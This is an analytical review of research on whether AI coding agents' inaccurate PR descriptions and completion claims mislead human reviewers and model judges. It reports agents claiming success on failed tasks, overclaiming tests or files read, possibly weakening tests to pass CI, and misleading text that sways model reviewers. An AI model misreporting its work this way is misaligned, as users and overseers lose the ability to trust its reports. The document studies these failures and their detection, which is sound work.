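Inaccurate descriptions probably mislead reviewers sometimes, but nobody seems to have measured how often. Maintainers on GitHub reject PRs more often when the description disagrees with the code, but most of that difference probably comes from unfinished PRs rather than from reviewers noticing the mismatch. Experiments with other kinds of text shown during code review suggest that what reviewers read affects where they look, but none tested a false description.

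### The experiment that would show it

Researchers could test this by giving three groups of reviewers the same diff with a false description, a true description or no description, and counting the defects each group misses. In the upload example, the diff contains a loop that retries after any error, including a rejected password. One group would read the false sentence "The client retries only after a timeout." Another would read the true sentence "The client retries after any error", and the third would see only the diff. If fewer reviewers noticed the password problem with the false sentence than with no description, the sentence misled some of them.

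The true sentence nearly reveals this defect, so the diff should contain a second defect that neither description mentions, such as a failed attempt that leaves half a file on the server. How often reviewers find the second defect would show whether having any description draws their attention away from the rest of the diff.

If half of reviewers found the password problem without a description and 35% found it after reading the false sentence, the experiment would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two bug-finding experiments described below had 85 and 29 participants in total.

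There seems to be no published experiment that varies agent-written descriptions while keeping the diff the same, although one could have been missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes repository studies that link characteristics of agents' descriptions to reviewers' engagement and merge outcomes. These studies observe PRs as they occur, so they can't control the description and diff in this way.

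### Why maintainers rejected the flagged PRs

The main observational evidence comes from Gong and colleagues, who used a formula to flag 406 PRs as highly inconsistent with their descriptions. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged PRs and 80.0% of the others. The flagged PRs that merged took an average of 55.8 hours to do so, compared with 16.0 hours for the other merged PRs.

Many of the flagged PRs were probably empty drafts that an agent had abandoned. A maintainer can close such a draft without checking its description, so the rejections don't necessarily show that reviewers spot false descriptions. The results for individual agents support the abandoned-draft explanation.

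| Agent | Flagged PRs | Flagged PRs accepted | Other PRs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 flagged PRs, but would have merged about 281 if they had accepted each agent's flagged PRs at that agent's usual rate. Copilot accounts for 131 of the 166 fewer merges, or about four-fifths. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged PRs and 82% for unflagged ones, and Codex is the only remaining agent whose gap is too large to attribute to chance.

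The gap for Codex could mean that some reviewers noticed the mismatch. It could also arise if an agent that misunderstands a task tends to write both bad code and a bad description, because reviewers would then reject more of these pull requests even without reading the descriptions.

Gong and colleagues tried to rule out some alternative explanations with a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of changed code. Inconsistency still predicted lower acceptance and slower merging. However, none of these controls measures whether the agent finished the work. The amount of changed code partly reflects this, but a smooth adjustment for size may not capture the sudden drop in acceptance expected when a PR contains no code. Gong and colleagues say that their data don't establish a cause.

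They also classify the effect on acceptance as small (Cramér's V of 0.166, on a scale from 0 to 1), but a gap of 52 percentage points is not small for the flagged PRs. The value is low largely because only 1.7% of the 23,247 PRs have the flag, so it explains little of the overall variation in acceptance.

The merge times are even weaker evidence. Codex is again the only agent with a gap beyond chance (38.6 hours for flagged PRs and 5.7 for others). Copilot's flagged PRs merged faster than its other PRs, but there were only eight of them. The overall average also seems to depend on a few very slow PRs. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged PRs, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. If both sets of figures are right, the other three averaged about 850 hours, or five weeks. Gong and colleagues describe the difference in averages as roughly 40 wasted hours per PR, but a PR can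 wait for days without anyone working on it.

The flagged PRs had fewer reviews than the others (0.42 per PR, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64). One might expect more discussion if reviewers had been struggling to reconcile the descriptions with the code. Both differences are negligible by Gong and colleagues' measure, but abandoned drafts would produce differences in the same direction.

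The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of subtle errors, because the formula doesn't detect them. A PR with the sentence about timeouts would be in the group with 80.0% acceptance. If every reviewer believed such sentences, those PRs would merge at the normal rate and the table would look the same.

### False descriptions that merged

PRs that merged despite a false description would be the most informative. Gong and colleagues flagged 115 merged PRs, and if their formula is as precise for these as it was in their labelled sample, about 85 had a description that didn't match the code. The true number may be lower, because the formula is best at catching empty PRs, which rarely merge. The paper doesn't follow these PRs further, so we don't know whether the false part concealed a defect or whether anyone noticed it later. Some cases must be harmless, such as a correct fix whose description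 mentions a test the agent never wrote.

It's unclear how many of the 115 merged PRs a person read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent PRs in the same collection of popular repositories had no recorded human review activity. If that rate also held for the merged PRs, only about 18 would have had a human review or comment. Some maintainers read a PR without leaving either, but a merge is poor evidence that a description persuaded someone.

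Codex wrote about 80 of the 115. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex's PRs reached their final state in a median of 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. Someone who first saw such a PR on GitHub would barely have had time to read the description, though the developer may have read the diff in Codex before opening the PR.

Researchers could test whether false descriptions let defects through by looking at what happens after the merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this for AI-authored PRs at one company, but did not examine their descriptions. Within a week of merging a PR labelled as AI-authored, developers were about five percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository. They were also about five points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which earlier defects should not cause.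 The two increases differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, so the developers were apparently just busier.

The same method could compare merged PRs that have true descriptions with those that have false ones. It would need a better way to link each PR to its later fixes, because the company data did not show which files each PR changed.

### Well-organised descriptions

A description's style could also influence reviewers, whether or not the description is true. Watanabe and colleagues compared five agents' writing styles with reviewers' responses across 33,596 PRs. Codex stood out for its use of headings and lists, and its PRs had the highest merge rate (82.6%) and the shortest time to completion. Copilot, which writes long descriptions with many code samples, had the lowest merge rate (43.0%), and its PRs took a median of 13.0 hours to complete. Watanabe and colleagues conclude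 that structured descriptions are associated with faster responses and suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change.

Only one of the five agents compared used much structure. Codex also made smaller changes than the others, which are easier to review however the agent describes them. Cursor is a counterexample, because it writes mostly plain text and received the most negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate (65.2%). Which agent wrote the PR explained less than 2% of the variation in how long reviewers took to first comment. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain their results, and they did not measure whether the descriptions were accurate.

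### What developers say they read

Interviews give a better idea of how a false account could mislead someone. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The participants rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards, often with shortcuts.

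One shortcut was to skim the agent's summary of its changes. A developer described reading the agent's reasoning and closing summary, then deciding that it "did the right thing based on what it said". In the upload example, this developer would read that the client retries only after a timeout, see a retry loop in the code and probably be satisfied. Another developer asked the agent to diagram how data moves through a large PR, to check whether the main parts connected properly. The diagram may well be useful, but the agent produced it too, so a misunderstanding about the code could appear in both the summary and the diagram.

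Five participants used the plan they had agreed with the agent as a guide to what it had done. This is riskier than reading a summary, because the agent writes the plan before it does the work. If the plan was to retry only after timeouts and the agent then wrote a loop that catches every error, the plan would support the false claim that the code retries only after timeouts.

Participants also relied more on agents when they didn't know the technology. One reported usually having to trust the model about unfamiliar libraries. Another, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". A reviewer in that position can read the whole diff and still be unable to tell that a statement about it is false.

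Other participants were much stricter. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's when the agent's code had to fit into an existing system. Several relaxed their checks for prototypes, where a missed defect does little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness.

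The interviews can't measure how many defects these habits let through. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who delegate longer jobs may depend more on summaries. Yang and colleagues do cite one direct observation, from a 2024 study by Ferdowsi and colleagues of how programmers validate AI-generated code. A participant in that study relied on a code comment that described behaviour the code didn't have.

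### The cost when a developer objects

A false claim takes time to resolve even when the reader catches it. Yang and colleagues studied 286 cases where a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded work by the agent (median 5.57). A few long cases raise the averages, and in one case out of ten the work lasted more than half an hour.

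The minutes cover the agent's responses and commands, including some waiting. They leave out the time between an agent's answer and the user's next message, when the developer might be reading code or testing the program, so they don't measure human labour.

In another respect, the figures overstate the effort caused by the false claim, because they include finishing the work. The agent that reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository first tried another branch name, then discovered the mistake, connected to the contributor's fork and pushed the changes there. An honest report that the PR still lacked the changes would have saved the user from having to discover the problem and question the claim, but most of the agent's later work would still have been necessary.

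Developers also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these exchanges, in 40.3% of their messages compared with 17.9% in a random sample from other sessions. The rate was still 30.7% after Yang and colleagues removed each developer's first objection. But software that doesn't work annoys people regardless of what the agent claimed about it, and the comparison sessions weren't matched for whether the software worked.

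All of these developers noticed something wrong. If a developer believes a false claim, the harm may come later, when the defect reaches users, and the data don't include that harm. The earlier comparison with Tang and colleagues' data suggested that more than half of reports with unfaithful claims draw no visible objection.

### Experiments with true comments

Before coding agents became common, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether text beside a diff changes what reviewers find. They asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java changes, each with three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. About half of the developers saw a comment, presented as a previous reviewer's, that pointed out one of those two bugs. Spadini and colleagues expected these developers to find the other bug of that type more often and to overlook the third.

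| Bug in the comment | Found the matching bug, with comment | Found the matching bug, without | Found the different bug, with comment | Found the different bug, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when a caller passes an empty value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Wrong result in an unusual case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment had a large effect when it was about a type of bug that reviewers rarely look for. Most Java reviewers assume that the calling code won't pass an empty value, and the comment reminded them to check. A comment about an ordinary logic error made no clear difference.

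Spadini and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the comments distracted developers from the different bug, and they conclude that visible comments do no harm. That conclusion is too strong for groups this small. In the first change, 67% of developers who saw the comment found the different bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it. The gap could be due to chance, but the comment could also have caused it.

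As in this experiment, a short text in a PR description can change what a reviewer checks, but the effect may go in a different direction. The comments in the experiment were true, came from someone other than the author, and warned of a problem. A false description such as "The client retries only after a timeout" comes from the author and implies that there is nothing to look for. Such a sentence seems likely to make reviewers check less, but the experiment did not test any reassuring text.

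Some of the developers said they missed bugs because they had assumed that the tests covered the unusual cases. They could see the test code on the same page. A reviewer who has only an agent's statement that all tests pass might make the same assumption with less evidence.

In a later experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. The developers worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that correctly listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatic. Those working alone commented on many different parts of the code, while those who received a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned. Developers who received a review kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but they did not find a larger number of serious problems than developers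 working alone.

An agent's description might steer attention in the same way. A reviewer who reads about a retry loop, new log messages and a pause between attempts will probably look at those parts first, and may never reach a library upgrade that the description doesn't mention. But Tufano and colleagues gave reviewers a list of faults, which prompts them to check each one in a way that a description of finished work doesn't.

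In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people real code changes, each with a model's recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the system most when it explained its recommendation in detail, with notes inside the diff, but they followed the recommendation most often (89.22% of the time) when they saw only a list of review comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detailed explanations may prompt people to question a recommendation. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that anyone was misled, since following a correct recommendation is sensible. But the result suggests that asking reviewers how much they trust a description would be a poor substitute for counting the defects they miss.

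Some evidence also suggests that reviewers check what a model gives them rather than simply accepting it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviewers took longer when a tool showed them AI-generated patches for the problems they had raised. Engineers reported that they felt obliged to read and check each patch before accepting the change. Review times returned to normal when the team hid the patches from reviewers behind a click. However, reviewers may feel less responsible for checking a description, because it won't go into the product as a patch will.

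## Do an agent's claims mislead model reviewers?

Favourable text often makes a language model more willing to approve the work it is reviewing. It is less clear that it also makes the model worse at telling good work from bad. In the largest study of false completion claims, the model reviewers did little better than chance whether or not they could read the agent's words, so the claims can't have been the main reason they did poorly. Many of the models tested are now old, and few of the experiments involved a pull request.

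### Approving more or judging worse

In a hypothetical test, a model reviewer judges 100 good changes and 100 bad ones. It first reads only the diffs, then starts again with the diffs and descriptions that call every change complete and tested. The descriptions could cause an approval shift, making the reviewer more willing to approve any change, good or bad. They could also reduce its discrimination, its ability to tell good changes from bad ones. This might happen if the reviewer checked the points in the description instead of reading the rest of the code.

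| What the reviewer reads | Good changes rejected | Bad changes approved | Bad share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 27% |
| Diff and description, with an approval shift | 10 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 34% |
| Diff and description, with lost discrimination | 33 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 41% |

Either way, the descriptions raise the number of approved bad changes from 30 to 47. Researchers can't tell the two effects apart by testing only bad changes, so they also need to measure the error rate on good ones.

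The difference matters because an approval shift may be easy to fix. If the reviewer has only become more lenient, telling it to be stricter could bring both error rates back to where they were. If it has become worse at telling good changes from bad ones, the same instruction would make it approve fewer bad changes only by making it reject even more good ones.

Real judges can have a low rate of one kind of error and still be useless. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into an agent's correct runs. A judge based on a small Llama 3.1 model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. A larger model, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected these faults, because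 it read the same text as for the matching correct runs, which it flagged just as often.

### Comments that call the code correct

A two-word comment can produce a large approval shift. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong human-written solution to each. They deleted all existing comments and asked six models whether each solution was correct. Then they added the comment "correct code" at the top and asked again. These are the results for Python from four of the judges:

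| Judge | Right solutions approved, no comment | Right solutions approved, with comment | Wrong solutions approved, no comment | Wrong solutions approved, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

Every judge approved more solutions, both right and wrong. But the gap between its approval rates for the two, which roughly measures how well it tells them apart, changed much less. The gap fell from 48 to 43 points for GPT-4o and rose from 45 to 48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across these four judges and four of the languages, it shrank by an average of only 0.3 points. The comment therefore seems to have made the judges more lenient, with almost no effect on their ability to distinguish right solutions from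 wrong ones.

Comments that misdescribed the code instead made the judges stricter and less accurate. Moon and colleagues had a model write two or three comments that falsely described what each solution does. With these comments, GPT-4o's approval rate for Java fell from 86.5% to 59.8% for correct solutions and from 36.7% to 21.5% for incorrect ones. Across the same judges and languages, the gap between the approval rates for correct and incorrect solutions shrank by about 10 points.

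This experiment doesn't show that a false PR description will make a model reviewer stricter. Its comments contradicted the task, which gave the judge a reason to reject the code. An agent that overclaims usually says it did what the user asked. A claim like "Fixes the reported timeouts" agrees with the request whether or not it is true, so its effect may be closer to that of "correct code".

Features that don't affect correctness also influenced the judges. The judges tended to reject more solutions when a comment implied that the author was new to coding, and to approve more when Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with long random strings. Adding eight unused functions to the Python solutions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's approval rate from 80% to 89% for correct solutions and from 37% to 53% for wrong ones.

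Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict helped only a little. The "correct code" comment raised its approval of wrong Python solutions by 6.7 points with this step and 11.7 without it. Its approval of correct solutions rose by about 8 points either way. Writing tests also lowered the model's average accuracy on code without any comment from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. But later experiments found similar shifts in newer models.

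### Newer judges and reported checks

The closest test of a claim like "all 212 tests pass" is in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026). They asked eight models whether samples of C and C++ code contained a security vulnerability, using 435 vulnerable samples and 435 matching safe ones. They showed the models the same code with two versions of the prompt, one saying the code had passed the pre-merge security checks and the other saying it had failed them. The table shows how much more often each model flagged the code when the prompt reported a failed check instead of a pass.

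| Judge | Change for vulnerable code (points) | Change for safe code (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +21.6 | +22.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +20.4 | +18.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.6 | +21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10.1 | +12.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.7 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.8 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

For seven of the eight models, a reported pass made the judge less likely to flag both vulnerable and safe code. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that such context changes how willing a model is to flag code but doesn't improve how well it detects vulnerabilities. The results fit that conclusion, but these judges could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code in the first place. In a related test that varied the supposed author of the code, between 49% and 55% of the samples they flagged were vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected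 from flagging at random.

A reviewer may be right to give some weight to a reported check, because in ordinary work a reported pass is at least weak evidence that the code is correct. In the experiment it was no evidence, because the researchers attached the same statement to every sample, but the models had no way to know that. The danger is that a reviewer may give an agent's unsupported claim as much weight as a CI result.

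The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. When the prompt reported that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6's flag rate rose by 28 percentage points on vulnerable samples and 32 on safe ones, while GPT-5.2's fell by 9 and 11 points, respectively.

An average effect near zero can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost the same number of vulnerabilities whether the prompt named a principal security engineer or a junior developer as the author. But it caught 27 vulnerabilities under only one of the two prompts, 12 with the junior developer and 15 with the engineer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases that cancel out. Some of the 27 differences could instead be random, since the models' answers weren't fully repeatable.

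Notes can also affect a model judge that chooses between two pieces of code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave small Qwen models and a GPT model pairs of candidates, one right and one wrong, with notes favouring the candidate shown first. One note called it "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness". In code-repair tasks, this note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74% to 84% when the praised candidate was right, and lowered it from 80% to 68% when that candidate was wrong. Average accuracy across the two cases barely changed, so the note mainly moved the choice towards the candidate it praised.

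One favourable note had the opposite effect, as Qwen3-4B chose a candidate less often when the note called its answer extended and highly detailed. These numbers also come from a weak judge, because the general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs. The GPT model's accuracy at choosing between unit tests also fell, from 77% to 63%, when a note credited the right candidate with rich formatting and engaging trivia. But Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the notes on the right candidate, so the fall could reflect a bias against that candidate or worse judgement in general.

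The reviewer's instructions can also shift its verdicts. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected more correct code when the prompt asked them to justify their verdict and propose a fix. Such a prompt would partly offset a shift toward approval, but it would also lead to unnecessary repairs.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that deliberately misleading PR text can make a model reviewer detect fewer known defects, and that the reviewer detected the defects it had missed when the text was withheld.

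### Agents that claimed success and failed

The experiments with code judges used comments and notes that researchers wrote. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) instead studied agents' own claims. Advani looked for false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but a programmatic check of the end state shows that it failed.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In one typical false success, the agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models, and 1,730 of the runs failed. Advani used text patterns to sort the failures by their closing message. A human check of 200 failures agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of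 cases.

| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failures. The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. Across models, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

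The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. An agent would find it harder to claim that a phone was working if the customer could try it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from those in the other domains.

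Advani then tested whether five models could identify false successes. Each model read a run, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its confidence. The test set had roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones, along with a similar number of honest failures.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge considers a randomly chosen false success more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions. A simple text classifier that Advani trained on other runs scored about 0.83, so the transcripts did contain signs of failure.

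### Removing the agent's words

Advani argues that the judges scored poorly because they took confident closing language as evidence of completion. If that were the main reason, their scores should have improved a lot when they could no longer read it. Advani tested this by removing the closing message in one condition and all of the agent's prose in another.

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Full transcript and task specification |
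|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |
| Average of all five | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 | |

Removing the closing message raised the judges' average score by only 0.03. Removing all of the agent's prose raised it by less than 0.02, which left the judges close to guessing. Advani gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but with about 200 runs, chance alone could move a single score by roughly 0.08 in either direction.

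A lack of information about the task does not fully explain the judges' poor results. Three of them also received the task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best score was 0.632. The prompts may have contributed, because most required an immediate verdict with no written reasoning. Advani also shortened tool results to 300 characters when preparing the runs for the classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, some of the evidence may have been missing.

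The agents' claims could still have made the judges more lenient. AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks the runs, so it stays the same if a confident closing message makes every run look equally more successful. Agents that succeeded and agents that failed presumably ended with similar messages, so removing the messages could have made a judge stricter about all of the runs without affecting its AUROC.

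Advani reports a difference in the judges' scores that looks like an approval shift. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated how "completed" each run was on a scale from 0 to 1, and they scored runs with assertive closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani takes this as evidence that confident language misled the judges.

That may be partly true, but an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, and a judge is right to believe it. The difference in scores therefore combines a justified response to admissions with a possible mistake about claims. The judges also ranked honest failures as more failed than false successes in all 25 combinations of judge and instructions, including those without any agent prose. The record of the agent's actions must have contributed too, perhaps because it shows a transfer when an agent gives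 up and hands the customer to a person.

A small experiment that changed only the closing message gives clearer evidence. Advani took runs in which the agent had failed and said so, and had GPT-4o rewrite the last message as a confident report of success. As reviewers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. The rewrite also removed the admission of failure, so the effect may not come from the claim of success alone. Because there was no matching test on successful runs, the experiment shows that a closing message can change a verdict, but not whether reviewers become worse at telling successful runs from failed ones.

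### AppWorld and the age of the models

Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps for email, shopping and music. The agent records its own status as "success" or "fail" in a database, so its language doesn't need to be interpreted. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure covers only the two of four agent designs that ever recorded a "fail" status.

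The judges appeared to do even worse on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.537, but this score is not evidence that they failed to recognise failure. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and included no true successes. A perfect judge would therefore have called all 200 runs failures with equal confidence and scored 0.5. The comparison can show only whether a judge treats the two kinds of failure differently.

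The AppWorld agents used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. The five judges included GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Current models may well do better. The tasks are also a poor match for code review. A customer-service judge has to decide whether a refund went through, while a code reviewer has to predict how new code will behave and can often run it.

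### A false sentence after correct work

In 50 support-desk runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, so the agent's work was correct and only its account was false. Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from 2024, read the full record with instructions to check each step and flagged only 9 of the 50. Of the four different promises used, it caught one in all 8 runs where it appeared, and the other three in 1 of 42 runs.

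The same judge flagged all 200 runs in which the agent's actions were faulty but its reply was unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and none of the 100 correct runs. These faults were artificial and followed a simple script, so a real repository would be much harder. But the contrast suggests that a reviewer can check the work carefully and still let through false statements about it.

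In the upload example, a model reviewer might run the new code, confirm that the retry works, and approve the PR without questioning the claim "No other callers are affected". The reviewer may also claim to have read files it never opened, as agents did in OverclaimBench, so its own report needs checking too.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

An agent that reviews its own work in the same session can see all its earlier reasoning and claims. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh session does better. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 items in Korean: 10 pieces of code, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Each item was then given five planted errors, 150 in total. One error, for example, made a function for counting business days include Saturdays.

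The same model reviewed every item three times in each of four ways. Song counted a reported problem as correct if it matched a planted error, and scored the reviews with F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value against fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
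| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Subagent | The original request and the item | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, repeated review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Only the difference between a fresh session and a repeated review in the same session is statistically significant. In the first version of the paper, Song also claimed that a fresh session had an advantage over the other two methods, but withdrew that claim after re-examining the records. In one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output and excluded the run. With that run included, all three differences would be significant.

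The remaining advantage isn't consistent across runs either. The fresh session had the highest F1 only in the first run and was level with the repeated review in the third. Its lead over a single same-session review on code (40.7% against 37.0%) was not tested for significance.

The model reported more problems when it reviewed in the same session, with an average of 5.6 per item compared with 4.5 in the fresh session. Most of the extra reports did not match a planted error, although some could have described real problems that nobody had planted. A more lenient reviewer should have reported fewer problems, so this experiment offers no sign that seeing its own account made the model more approving.

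Song suspects that the session history anchors the model to its earlier decisions, but did not measure this and lists language as a serious alternative explanation. The same-session reviews were in Korean, while the fresh-session and subagent reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. Song therefore can't say which way the language difference biased the result.

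The fresh session and the subagent both reviewed in English, so language doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap falls just short of statistical significance, but if it is real, it suggests that the subagent did worse because it knew the original request. A reviewer could find errors like the Saturday one without knowing what the user had asked for, so the result provides little evidence about reviewers that have to decide whether a change meets its specification.

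The errors were also planted, so the model had not reasoned its way to them as it would to its own mistakes. Song cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from someone else. If that also holds for coding agents, a fresh session could help more with real mistakes than it did with the planted ones.

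## Can the claims be checked before a reviewer relies on them?

Software can check many of an agent's claims before a reviewer reads them, using the diff, a fresh test run or the trajectory. The most accurate published detector found about 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of real reports, but it needs the trajectory, so a maintainer who has only the PR page can't use it.

### Checks that need only the diff

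The easiest check is to score how well each description matches its diff. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest highlighting PRs with unusually low similarity scores, and Gong and colleagues' formula could be used the same way. Both methods could flag some badly mismatched PRs, but they would miss one false sentence in an otherwise accurate description.

A second description, written by a model that has seen only the diff, might reveal a false claim in the agent's description. Another model lists the points on which the two descriptions differ. For example, the agent might write that an upload client retries only after a timeout, while the second description states that it retries after any error. The comparison can also reveal omissions. If only the second description mentions an upgraded library, the agent probably left it out.

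This works only if the second model is accurate about details. It might omit the retry condition or get it wrong, as the older models that Liu and colleagues tested sometimes did. So when the two texts disagree, the reviewer knows which lines to read but not which text is right. There seems to be no published test of statement-by-statement comparison on agents' PRs, though one could have been missed.

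### Running the code again

A reviewer or a CI service can check a claim such as "All 212 tests pass" by running the agent's test command on the PR's latest commit, in a clean copy of the project, and comparing the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests with the report. This shows whether the claim is true of that commit, but passing tests are still weak evidence that the code is correct.

Rerunning the tests can check "Fixes the reported timeouts" only if one of them covers the timeouts. It can't check a claim about the past, such as "I reproduced the timeout before changing anything", because it shows only what the code does now.

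Cursor's cloud agents automatically try to fix CI failures in the PRs they create, up to 10 times per PR, according to the company's documentation page *Capabilities*. They skip any check that already fails on the commit the PR started from. A reviewer may then see a passing result that took several attempts. The result still comes from an independent service, but the agent may have written the description before the repairs, and each attempt is another chance to pass by weakening a test. Reading the commits made after the first failure would show whether the agent weakened a test.

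### Comparing each claim with the session

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check reports against trajectories. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the relevant part of the trajectory that preceded it. The input excludes anything that happened after the report, such as the user's complaint.

The detector first picks out the checkable claims, then compares each one with the records, guided by the four categories of error that the researchers found in earlier cases. For each claim, it returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with the relevant excerpt and a reason.

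In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded more items only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim. As a baseline, GPT-6 Astra was given the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, and it did not flag this one.

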